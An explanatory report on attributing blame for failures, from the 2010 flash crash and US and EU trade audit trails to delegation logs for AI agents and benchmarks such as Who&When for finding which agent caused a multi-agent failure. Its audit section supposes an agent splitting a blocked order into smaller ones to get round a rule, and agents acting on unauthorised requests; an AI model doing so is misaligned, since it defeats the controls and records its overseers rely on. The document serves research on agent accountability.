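In the civil settlement, Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. The CFTC connected the imbalance to the crash by citing the regulators' preliminary finding in 2010 that it contributed to a sudden loss of liquidity, which, together with other events, contributed to the fall in prices. The CFTC's claim is therefore that Sarao contributed indirectly to the crash, which is much weaker than the claim in headlines that he crashed the market.

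The courts could establish that Sarao broke the rules, and penalise him for it, without deciding whether the crash would have happened without him. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, for the scheme as a whole, and one of spoofing, for orders he placed on 10 March 2014. The specific US ban on spoofing took effect only in July 2011, so his orders on the day of the crash could not have broken it, although they could still count as fraud and manipulation. He agreed to pay more than $38 million in the civil case. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that the judge in the criminal case sentenced him to a year of home detention, after he had spent four months in a London jail and then helped the government identify other cheats.

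Aldrich and colleagues think the crash would probably have happened without Sarao's orders. They bought CME's record of orders at the ten published price levels, timed to the millisecond, and confirmed that the sell side became much heavier in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the market. They found little or no relationship between such imbalances and later prices on a variety of sample days, whereas the government's experts had found significant effects. The timing also favours Sarao somewhat, since the abrupt fall began at about 2:42, after he had withdrawn the orders. They also argue that even if he was a but-for cause, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen the result.

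They concede that nobody can disprove afterwards that some algorithms were searching deep in the order book for signs of selling, and that those signs helped to drive ordinary investors out of the market.

### Why good records left the cause open

These explanations are largely compatible. The market was short of buyers, a large seller needed many of them quickly, and the fast traders could pass contracts along but not absorb them. Sarao's orders may have made buyers warier earlier in the afternoon. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, add that traders who normally keep prices equal across exchanges stopped doing so, which left sellers dependent on the buyers at a single venue. They report in INSEAD Knowledge that the shares where this happened first were also the first to crash. All of these factors could have contributed. The accounts conflict over stronger claims,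 such as whether Sarao's orders had any appreciable effect on prices, or whether a sale of 1.3% of the day's volume could be decisive.

To settle those questions, somebody would have to rerun the afternoon with one action removed. Aldrich and colleagues point out that nobody can, and that analysts don't have the specifications of the algorithms that were active. A trade record shows what each program did with the actual order book, but whether the fall would have stopped at 1% without the Waddell & Reed sale depends on what those programs would have done with a different one. To work that out, an investigator needs the programs themselves, or at least a good model of them.

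Removing the fast traders is an even less definite thought experiment. Without the 16 accounts, the crash might have been worse, because they did a third of normal trading and bought at the start of the fall. It might have been milder if they had stayed but been barred from selling in the last few seconds. This is close to diffuse causation, although one of the participants was cheating.

Kirilenko and colleagues' dataset had account identifiers but no unexecuted orders, while Aldrich and colleagues' dataset had the orders but no traders' names. Regulators could in principle combine the two kinds of data, and the later reporting laws make this easier.

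### The US audit trail

The SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash. At the time, its staff had to assemble the history of an order from separate exchange records and from "blue sheets", questionnaires that brokers filled in on request, later electronically. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes that process as slow and prone to error. Under the rule the SEC adopted in 2012, exchanges and brokers report orders and trades to one database, which links the stages of each order across markets. The exchanges declared the system fully implemented in July 2024.

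The audit trail covers US shares and options on them. It does not cover futures, so it would not have recorded the E-mini orders of Waddell & Reed or Sarao. It also does not require a code identifying the algorithm behind an order.

The Consolidated Audit Trail now collects less personal information than the SEC first planned. The original plan required brokers to report customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. Critics objected that a single database of every investor's identity and trades would threaten privacy and attract hackers. In 2020 the SEC dropped the requirement to report individuals' social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers, and in February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and let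 the exchanges delete the personal data already collected.

The CAT Customer ID remains. *The CAT's Out of Sync*, by SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, describes it as a transformed customer identifier. It lets an investigator see that orders at two brokers came from the same customer without learning who the customer is. To get the name, the SEC asks the brokers through the electronic blue sheets. This seems a reasonable compromise, since surveillance staff need to recognise a customer far more often than they need to name one, but it keeps regulators dependent on one of the systems that the audit trail was meant to improve on. According to Katten, a law firm, an early cost-savings plan would have abolished the customer identifier too.

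Cost has been as much of a problem as privacy. The SEC estimated in 2016 that the trail would cost $55.8 million a year, and the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's arrangement for sharing the cost. Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life* puts the 2026 budget, after several rounds of cuts, at about $156 million.

One of the cuts directly affects attribution. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports that since March the trail's operators may delete data more than three years old. The authorities charged Sarao four years and eleven months after the crash. Under a three-year limit, the orders in a similar case involving share trading could be deleted from the central database before investigators knew to look for them.

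On 20 November, the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the trail and fund its operation with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information as now. Katten's *Letting The CAT In* (2026) notes that the SEC still considers the trail necessary and blames its difficulties on decentralised governance, with 29 owners. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal is officially published.

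### An order in the EU's fields

The European Union requires more detail about who or what made each decision. Since January 2018, the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation has required investment firms to report their transactions to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. Under its detailed rules, firms must separately identify the client, the person or algorithm that chose the investment, and the person or algorithm that carried out the transaction.

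Take an Italian client, Giulia, who has given an investment firm a mandate to manage her savings at its discretion. One of the firm's algorithms decides to buy 500 shares for her. Another chooses the exchange and splits the purchase into smaller orders, which the firm places as a member of that exchange. The report on each resulting trade would include these fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Executing entity | The firm's legal entity identifier, a 20-character code |
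| Buyer | Giulia's Italian tax code, with her name and date of birth |
| Buyer decision maker | The firm's identifier again, since Giulia delegated the decision |
| Investment decision within firm | The firm's code for the algorithm that chose the shares |
| Execution within firm | The firm's code for the algorithm that placed the orders |

If Giulia had picked the shares herself, the firm would leave the decision-maker and investment-decision fields blank. If a portfolio manager had picked them, the manager's national identifier would replace the first algorithm's code. When a person and an algorithm are both involved in the execution, the firm must name whichever is primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. This keeps the record simple, but it means a preset rule decides who was primarily responsible, a question that investigators may later want to ask.

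Exchanges also keep a record of every order for five years, with the client, investment-decision and execution codes. The record includes cancelled orders, so a trader who did what Sarao did on a European exchange would leave entries identifying him even if none of his orders traded. Five years would just have covered the time between the crash and the charges against Sarao.

In this example Giulia is the principal and the firm is the owner, and the regulator can identify both. In the US, doing so now takes a further request to a broker. The EU still collects the personal details that the SEC no longer collects. Pressure to change the EU system has mostly been about duplication, because a firm may have to report the same trade under several EU laws. In June 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority began consulting on how to simplify the system.

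Each algorithm code must be unique to one set of computer code or one trading strategy, and the firm may not reuse it for another, so it works roughly as a version number. But each firm invents its own codes, so two firms that license the same algorithm can give it different ones. A regulator who sees both codes in a crash cannot tell from the reports that both firms were using the same software.

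The fields also omit the settings for a particular order. In the Waddell & Reed case, few people objected to the decision to hedge, and the execution algorithm was an ordinary one. The staff report drew attention to the algorithm's instructions, which were to target 9% of trading volume with no limit on price or time. An EU-style report would record the decision to sell separately from the algorithm that executed it, but an investigator would have to ask the firm for the instructions.

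## Delegation records for AI agents: agent, owner and policy identifiers

Every EU investment firm uses the same set of fields to report the client, the decision and the execution separately. AI agents have no equivalent common format. When a person gives an agent a task and the agent passes part of it on, the hand-offs form a delegation chain. An investigator has to trace this chain back to find out who authorised the final action. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that a project at NIST, the US standards institute, and industry guidelines both describe the lack of a standard format for these chains as a gap that blocks adoption by companies. Researchers, engineers and software firms have proposed formats, but each covers only part of the chain.

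### One order, four records

Dana, a buyer at a wholesaler, asks agent A to restock pumps for no more than €5,000. A finds a supplier and tells agent B, which places orders, to buy 40 pumps at €100 each. B uses a connector, a tool made by another company, to send the order to the supplier's ordering service. The service accepts it, and the supplier's available stock falls from 100 pumps to 60. Omar, the wholesaler's head of purchasing, owns both agents. An ideal set of records would look like this:

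| Field | A takes Dana's task | B takes A's task | Connector sends the order | Supplier's service accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | A, run 17 | B, run 4 | Connector, request 902 | Service, transaction 55 |
| Parent | None | A, run 17 | B, run 4 | Connector, request 902 |
| Owner | Omar | Omar | Connector's maker | Supplier |
| Principal | Dana | Dana | Dana | Dana, for the wholesaler |
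| Scope of authority | Buy pumps, up to €5,000 | Order 40 pumps, up to €4,000 | Send this order once | Fill this order once |
| Policy | Purchasing rules, version 12 | Purchasing rules, version 12 | Access rules, version 3 | Credit rules, version 8 |
| Model | Model M, version 2 | Model N, version 5 | None | None |
| State before and after | Task open; task passed to B | No order; order drafted | Order unsent; order acknowledged | 100 pumps; 60 pumps |
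| Signature | A's key | B's key | Connector maker's key | Supplier's key |

An investigator who starts from the 40 missing pumps can follow the parents back to A and then to Dana. The scope gets narrower at each hand-off, and software can enforce this. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), cryptographic credentials can prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it received, although a model may have chosen the original limits. If A misunderstands Dana and authorises the wrong kind of pump, the credential will enforce the wrong limit.

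The wholesaler would normally hold only the first two of these records. The connector's maker would hold the third and the supplier the fourth.

### What the existing designs record

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect to cover the permission at the start of the chain. These widely used protocols let people log in to one service through another, or let a calendar app read an airline itinerary. Dana would log in to an identity provider and register A there. One token (a small signed file) identifies Dana, and another identifies A and can list its capabilities and limitations. Dana then signs a delegation token that refers to both and sets the scope and an expiry date. A service that trusts the provider can check all three tokens before it accepts an order.

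South and colleagues suggest that when A hands work to B, B should reply with a structured version of the limits it has received, for A or Dana to approve and log. They prefer structured limits because a model may misread a phrase such as "sensitive data". These tokens are evidence of what Dana allowed, but Nian and colleagues point out that the scheme covers only the moment of authorisation, so B could hold a valid token and never order anything.

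Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, deal with recording the actions themselves. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a log with an entry for each tool call, decision or delegation. Every entry must include the agent's identifier and version, the session, the outcome and a hash of the previous entry. A hash is a short value computed from the content that changes if the content does, so an edited entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. The model's name, a signature and the governing policy are optional, and only entries for decisions have a field for the policy. No field identifies an owner or a principal.

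Even "instance" has more than one meaning. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposed extension of OpenID Connect, defines it as a specific running copy of an agent, typically for one task or conversation. In Sharif, an instance is an agent whose identifier should survive restarts, so only the session number distinguishes run 17 from run 18. Someone merging logs in the two formats could easily mistake many runs for one.

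*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) proposes recording each action in a "capsule". SCITT, which the IETF published in June 2026, is an architecture for append-only logs of signed statements. Mih requires a capsule even when a rule or a person stops the action, because readers cannot tell from a log of successes alone whether the safeguards ever worked. The capsule also records whether the software has only sent an order or has also received a response.

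Mih's capsule has a required "operator" field for the accountable customer on whose behalf the agent acted. In the pump order that would be the wholesaler, so the field would identify neither Omar nor Dana. An optional "epoch" identifier must change whenever the model or the policy does. If it differs between two orders, an investigator can tell that one of them changed, but needs another optional record to find out which.

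Microsoft (2026) released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April, with integrations for several agent frameworks. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026) requires every agent to have a human sponsor, and any child agent inherits the sponsor's email address. The child's identity record can also include its parent and its depth in the delegation chain. This is the strongest owner link in any of these designs, but only if the address is real. The software must check that the address contains an @ sign, and the field that records whether anyone has verified the sponsor defaults to "false".

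Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* adds optional fields for the approver and the policy version, but leaves both outside the hash that protects each entry. Someone could therefore change "version 12" to "version 11" without breaking the hash chain. Microsoft warns against relying on these fields to detect tampering and plans to protect them in the next version. The toolkit also favors speed over completeness by default, since its event exporter holds up to 1,024 waiting events and discards the oldest when it is full.

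| Design | Agent | Owner or principal | Policy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation tokens (South and colleagues) | Agent-ID token | Principal | Scope and expiry | Research proposal |
| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | Identifier, version, session | Neither | Optional reference | Individual draft; March version expired on 29 September |
| Action capsule (Mih) | Identity and version | One field for the accountable customer | Optional epoch, shared with the model | Individual draft; expires on 1 March 2027 |
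| Agent Governance Toolkit (Microsoft) | Identifier, optional parent | Human sponsor | Optional version | Released software; draft specifications |

The only widely adopted parts are OAuth and OpenID Connect, which South and colleagues extend. The IETF does not endorse individual drafts, and it advises citing drafts only as work in progress. Microsoft's toolkit is available to anyone, but that doesn't show how many companies use it.

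*Provable Authority* (2026) lists three payment protocols, one from Google, one from OpenAI and Stripe, and one from Visa. In Google's, the user's authorisation is a signed mandate that includes a hash of the transaction's contents, so it is valid only for that purchase.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues ask what the record must contain to support the verdict an auditor has to reach. They identify five conditions, and a system can fail any one while meeting the rest. Suppose the wrong pumps arrive and Omar wants to know why.

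- *Action recoverability* requires the log to contain the relevant actions in enough detail to reconstruct them. An entry for B's call to the connector is little use if it omits what B ordered.
- *Lifecycle coverage* extends this to retries, refusals and approvals. If a rule blocked B's first order and B then split it into two smaller ones, a log of completed orders would hide the workaround.
- *Policy checkability* requires every field that a rule depends on.
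- *Responsibility attribution* requires the chain from the action back to the principal.
- *Evidence integrity* requires protection against unnoticed changes. Nian and colleagues grade it from 0 to 3: no protection, append-only, linked by hashes, and signed.

The other four conditions depend on integrity, because a detailed log that anyone can edit proves very little.

They propose two measures of responsibility attribution. For an action s, let ρ(s) be its true chain, from the software that carried it out back to the person who started it. Let ρ̂(s) be the part that an auditor can recover from the log, counting from the software's end and stopping at the first gap. For n relevant actions:

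Attribution completeness = (number of actions for which |ρ̂(s)| = |ρ(s)|) / n

Attribution chain depth = (sum of |ρ̂(s)| over all n actions) / n

Suppose B's log entries omit the parent field:

| Action | True chain | Recoverable part | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads the supplier's prices | A, Dana | A, Dana | 2 of 2 |
| A passes the order to B | A, Dana | A, Dana | 2 of 2 |
| Connector sends the order | Connector, B, A, Dana | Connector, B | 2 of 4 |
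| B emails a confirmation | B, A, Dana | B | 1 of 3 |

Completeness is 2/4 = 0.5. Average chain depth is (2 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.75 links, compared with 2.75 for the true chains. Both shortfalls occur because B's entries lack the parent field. Adding it would raise completeness to 1 and average depth to 2.75.

Chain depth can be misleading on its own. A log that traced the connector's action to B and A but not to Dana would score 3 out of 4 yet fail to identify the principal. Systems with longer chains also tend to score higher even if they lose more links. Completeness avoids both problems, but it treats a chain with one missing link the same as a chain with no links recovered. An auditor also has to know the true chain to calculate completeness, which a firm can arrange in a test with planted orders but rarely after an incident.

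### What the experiments found

Nian and colleagues report three sets of experiments, all with their own tools. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, which they use as indirect evidence that the projects are not ready for audits. Many of the findings may be false alarms. When they scanned another system, OpenClaw, with a later version of the tool, automatic triage classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its plugins by design.

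The results on delay are more persuasive. Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call while producing signed records linked by hashes. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 hand-picked attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But its records covered only the immediate executor and the session, not the full chain of delegation behind them. In the pump order, Aegis could produce an excellent record of B's call without identifying Dana.

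The remaining experiment tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are missing. The method slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern that someone with the right key can detect later. In groups of four to six agents, it matched 82–87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was only 22–24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. Even a perfect result would not identify the person the agent was working for.

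Nian and colleagues have not yet run a complete audit of one deployed system against all five conditions.

### How the link to the principal breaks

The simplest failure is a shared credential. If agent B logs in to the supplier's service with Dana's credentials, the supplier's log will show Dana placing the order. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that services often log an agent's calls this way. If every agent in the purchasing department uses one account, the log identifies neither the agent nor the person. The paper recommends tokens with separate identifiers for the user and the agent. An existing token format has an "actor" field for this, but the field helps only if the supplier's service reads and logs it.

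Separate identifiers are still designed for one user per task. Suppose Dana and Lewis, another buyer, both ask A for pumps in a group chat, and A orders 60 for the two of them. A principal field that names only one of them is wrong for part of the order. South found no popular protocol that supports agents shared by several people, who may also have different permissions. Nian and colleagues add that a shared agent can reuse material from one user's task in another's, even without an attacker.

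Withdrawing permission is complicated for the same reason. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a scheme in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. That is sensible, since Lewis's work shouldn't stop just because Dana has changed jobs. But the person who authorises B can change while B keeps working, so each record has to include the chain in force at the time.

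Owner links can be missing from the start. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, has relied on a method that lets any program register itself and receive credentials. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or an accountable organisation. Investigators faced much the same problem with the accounts that flooded RubyGems. Links can also become outdated. If Omar leaves the wholesaler and nobody reassigns the agents, their sponsor's address will belong to someone who can no longer answer for them. South describes a proposal to manage agents in the systems companies use for staff accounts, with recorded owners and a formal procedure for removing an agent.

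An authorised agent that acts on an unauthorised request is harder to catch, as in the mail-server incident from *Agents of Chaos*. Suppose an intern with no authority to buy anything asks A to order 40 pumps. A still holds Dana's permission to spend up to €5,000, so the order passes every check, and the record lists Dana as the principal. The record correctly shows whose authority A used, but Dana knew nothing about the order. None of the four designs in the table requires a separate field for the person who made the request.

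A mandate like Google's would help because Dana would have to sign for this particular order. But signing for each order would require a great many signatures, and South expects that as agents multiply, people will face thousands of permission requests and start approving them by reflex. A reflexive signature is weak evidence that Dana meant to buy the pumps.

### Joining logs across organisations

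How far an investigator can follow a chain depends largely on who governs the agents in it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of deployment by the minimum governance that the interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. Omar can require A and B to use the same log format and can read both logs, so if a parent field is missing, his own department is at fault and can fix it.

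Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. The pump order is an example if the supplier and the wholesaler trade under such rules. Omar cannot make the supplier keep a log or hand one over unless the rules provide for it. *Open environments* have no central authority, and an agent may deal with other agents whose owners nobody has identified, as happened at RubyGems.

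Most of the technical difficulty arises between firms. Systems that identify a program by the machines it runs on work inside one company, but South notes that they don't naturally extend to a company that cannot see those machines. Vendors are also developing proprietary identity systems. The supplier may therefore be unable to interpret the wholesaler's "B, run 4", and the two logs may share only a price and an approximate time.

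Mih's solution is a shared reference for each exchange and a three-level scale for the evidence. At the lowest level, only the party that started the exchange has signed. At the next level, the other party has acknowledged receipt. At the highest level, both have signed the result. If the supplier later claims that B ordered 400 pumps, a result signed by both sides is much stronger evidence than the wholesaler's log alone. But the basic check only establishes that the references are present and well formed, so someone still has to verify the supplier's signature separately.

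Nian and colleagues list joint audit, in which each party holds only part of the record, as an open research problem. In an open environment, an unidentified counterpart may have no reason to sign, in which case the investigator has to work from traces.

### What a complete record leaves open

Even if all these problems were solved and every field in the pump order were present, B's signature would prove only that someone with B's private key signed the record. Mih states that a valid signature does not show that the key had authority to act for the operator. A thief with B's key could also produce a valid signature, so whoever checks the record needs a separate, current list of authorised keys. Likewise, a "confirmed" order means that the software received a response, not that anybody set aside 40 pumps. If that response was forged, the record would be wrong even though it was made honestly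 and signed properly.

Hashes and signatures protect an entry against later changes, but they don't guarantee that it was accurate when written. An owner who controls the only copy of a log might also leave entries out. Mih proposes registering records with an independent append-only log, which makes omission and backdating harder.

A policy identifier has a similar limit. "Purchasing rules, version 12" identifies the rule that allowed the order, but it is not evidence that the rule was sensible or that it caused B to choose this supplier.

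The oversold stock ledger shows how little complete delegation records can settle. If both sales had complete chains, valid signatures and correct policy versions, attribution completeness would be 1, the highest possible score, but the firm would still have oversold its stock. For joint outcomes, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph that has a link wherever one component's output influenced another's action. But the firm oversold because neither agent's sale influenced the other's, so the graph would connect the two agents only through the ledger.

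The most useful field here is the state before each sale, which would show that both agents read a balance of 10. Sharif's format may not show this, because it stores only hashes of an agent's inputs. To prove that B read 10, someone must have kept the original input.

*Provable Authority* proposes a way to prevent some of these collisions. Before an agent can act, the system reserves part of a shared limit in an indivisible step and then issues a single-use credential. If the firm had registered its 10 units as the limit, A's reservation of 7 would have left 3, and the system would have refused B's request.

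### The privacy cost

An identifier that lets an investigator trace an agent also lets other people track its user. If Dana uses one assistant for pumps, holidays and medical appointments, a permanent identifier for the assistant effectively identifies Dana. South and colleagues are particularly concerned about identity providers such as Google or Facebook, because a provider that handles every login can record which services the agent visits and build a profile.

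One way to protect privacy is to give the agent a different pseudonym at each service, so that the pump supplier and the clinic cannot match their records. The provider that issues the pseudonyms may still be able to. Another is to use a verifiable credential, a signed statement that the user or agent holds and can show in part. A supplier could check that Dana may spend €5,000 without learning anything else about her, and the provider need not take part in each check. South and colleagues consider this better for privacy, but say the established login systems have better-tested tools for tasks such as cancelling a credential. They expect many organisations to combine the two.

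Both replies make attribution harder. Investigators connected RubyGems to the German wiki by matching details across the two sites, and separate pseudonyms would remove one of the easiest details to match. Somebody also has to keep the key that links a pseudonym to a person and decide who may ask for it, as with the customer identifiers in the US audit trail.

Nobody can withdraw a capsule from a permanent log, so Mih bans end users' identities from capsules. The ban includes hashed identities, because anyone with a list of likely usernames can hash each one and look for a match. Sharif allows a firm to comply with the EU's right to erasure by replacing a deleted entry with a marker that preserves the chain of hashes. Nian and colleagues accept that full audit records can conflict with data-protection law and say they have not established which privacy measures would leave enough evidence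 for an audit.

Under Mih's rules, the permanent record of the pump order would identify the wholesaler but not Dana. Only the wholesaler's files would connect the order to her, and if it deleted them after a year, a later investigator could trace the order only to the firm.

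## Who&When: asking a language model which agent caused a failure

A complete delegation record identifies everyone who handled the pump order, but if the wrong pumps arrive, someone still has to read the log and work out which agent made the mistake. Such logs can be long, so developers would like a language model to do this. Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, tests how well models do it on 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. Each log is labeled with the agent that experts held responsible, the step where that agent went wrong and the reason for the failure.

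The logs come from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer questions from two existing tests of AI assistants. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single hand-designed team, Magentic-One, produced 58 of the logs, almost a third of the benchmark. Teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled automatically produced the other 126. The Magentic-One logs have between 5 and 130 steps.

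### Choosing one agent and one step

The experts read the logs and agreed on each label over several rounds. They did not rerun anything, so each label is their judgement of what would have happened if one step had gone better. The final labels also don't show whether the experts first disagreed.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured that disagreement on 289 logs from the same two sources. Three specialists worked independently and could flag any number of steps in a log. Of the steps that at least one specialist flagged, 16.2% were flagged by all three and 56.1% by only one. The paper attributes this to different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one specialist may expect a web search first, while another accepts starting with code.

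Annotators probably disagree less when picking one decisive step than when flagging every bad one, so these figures don't apply directly to Who&When. But they make it doubtful that every log has only one defensible label.

The formal definition is stricter than "the worst mistake". Let τ be a failed run, and let τ(i) be the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step i had acted correctly. Let Z equal 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The decisive error step is

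i* = min { i : Z(τ(i)) = 0 },

the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run. The responsible agent is whichever one acted at that step. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) spells out the counterfactual: everything before step i stays the same, an ideal action replaces the real one, and the agents and their environment then carry on under the same rules as before.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a short example from the benchmark in which a team had to count the films that two rankings had in common.

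| Step | What happened | Would correcting it rescue the run? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | WebSurfer, a browsing agent, retrieves a ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place | There is no error to correct |
| 16 | Assistant compares the rankings but leaves out *Demon Slayer* and counts the film just below it | Yes |
| 19 | The team answers five; the correct answer is six | Yes |

Correcting step 19 would also have produced the right answer, but step 16 came first, so Assistant is the responsible agent, which matches the benchmark's label.

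The formula alone has a loophole, because an ideal agent could rescue almost any run at step 1 by writing down the answer. Deng and colleagues close it by also requiring that the original step be an error. But judging whether a step is an error depends on what the agent should have done, and the specialists disagreed about that.

### Three ways to read a log

The Who&When paper tests three methods. In the first, the model reads the whole log and names the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred. In the second, the model sees the log one step at a time and judges after each step whether the decisive error has just occurred, stopping at the first yes. The third is a binary search in which the model chooses the half of the log it judges to contain the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

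For a log of 128 steps, the whole-log method needs one call to the model, binary search needs 7, and the step-by-step method needs up to 128. If every step is equally long and each step-by-step call includes the log so far, the model processes 1 + 2 + … + 128 = 8,256 steps' worth of text in a full step-by-step pass, compared with 128 + 64 + … + 2 = 254 in binary search.

Each method has a different weakness. A model that reads the whole log at once can see what each mistake led to, but has to find one line in a very long text. A model that reads step by step can focus on one action, but can't yet see whether a later agent corrects the mistake. In a binary search, the model can't recover from choosing the wrong half.

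In 2025 the best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step. Liao and colleagues' comparison with random guessing shows how weak the step score was. On the logs from automatically assembled teams, random guessing finds the step 19.1% of the time, while all three methods found it 16–18% of the time. On the Magentic-One logs, where random guessing scores 4.2%, they did slightly better than chance. Only the whole-log method was clearly better than chance at naming the agent on both sets of logs.

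Newer models do better with the same methods. Deng and colleagues reran all three on the full benchmark with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model:

| Method | Agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |

The whole-log method is the best of the three at naming the agent and the worst at finding the exact step, though it often misses by only one step. A developer who is going to read that part of the log anyway may not mind. The error matters more for assigning responsibility, because the adjacent step may belong to a different agent.

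### Tracing how an error spreads

Deng and colleagues' own method, DeFA, appears to have the highest scores on the full benchmark by late 2026. It scored 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step, also with GLM-5.2. DeFA first has the model map which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what later agents did with it, and picks the decisive error from the resulting graph. In the film example, the graph runs from step 12 to 16 to 19, and comparing steps 12 and 16 shows that the missing film was available when Assistant left it out.

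Liao and colleagues work backwards from the step at which the failure became visible, and separately look for loops in which agents keep retrying the same thing without progress. Their method found the decisive step in 32.8% of the Magentic-One logs and 50.0% of the others, or about 45% overall. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so their results are not directly comparable with DeFA's. Three newer models did worse with the same method, perhaps because Liao and colleagues had developed it around GPT-4o.

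Both methods end with the model judging whether correcting a candidate step would have made the run succeed. The model judges this from the log, as the human experts did, and nobody makes the correction to test the answer.

*Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark from 2026, creates labeled failures from actual successful runs. It replays each run exactly up to some step and inserts one error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the cases in which the error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes. DeFA found the exact step of the error in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text logs.

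That score may overstate how well the method works, because an inserted error can leave clues that a natural one would not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark, the agent's written reasoning stops after the inserted error. Picking the last step that contains reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time and requires no understanding of the task.

### Rerunning with one step changed

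Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished log is not enough to support a causal claim. A reader can see that a mistake and a failure occurred in the same run, but not that one caused the other. They want investigators to restore the run to the point in question, change one thing and let it continue.

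Several methods do some version of this. *DoVer* (2025) makes a specific edit to a suspected step, keeps everything before it, and checks whether the new run succeeds or at least gets further. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) restarts the system and feeds it the recorded results of its earlier calls, checking that each call matches the record, then switches to live execution at the changed step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) saves money by watching only the next three steps, which can confirm that the agent avoided the error but not that the task would have succeeded. *AgenTracer* uses replay to label training data for a small model, which can then diagnose new failures from their logs alone.

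Language models choose their words partly at random, so a rerun can succeed by luck. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reruns a step many times and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. When steps interact, it uses Shapley values to divide credit among them, averaging each step's contribution over the different orders in which the steps could be added. So far its author has validated it only on artificial examples with known causes.

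Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a placebo. Their agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding late deliveries, one agent to a run. A second model reads a failed run and chooses one step and one replacement action. The software restores the shop to its exact state before that step, makes the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also continues five times from the same point with the agent's original action. The score is

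causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

Subtracting the placebo's success rate is essential because a model could otherwise get credit for repairs that did nothing. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

They tested 13 models on 62 failures. xAI's Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points, and the smallest gain was 32.3 points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

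They also tried scoring the models by agreement with a label, using the step that most other models chose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first by this measure but eighth in causal repair, so agreeing on where a run went wrong is evidently a different skill from fixing it.

Replay depends on restoring the complete state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once they saved that too, the differences disappeared.

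None of the differences changed the final result, and no language model took part in the test, so it is unclear how relevant the test is to real attributions. Still, comparing two restored copies would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend publishing how often an unedited replay matches the original run, and found no existing replay method for which this rate is published.

### How a correct label can mislead

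One of Canale and Soulis's failures shows how many answers a single run can support. An agent took 44 steps to handle a customer's claim for late deliveries, and the run failed because the final email to the customer was missing something or had not been sent correctly. Thirteen models proposed repairs:

| Repair | Success with the repair | Success with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
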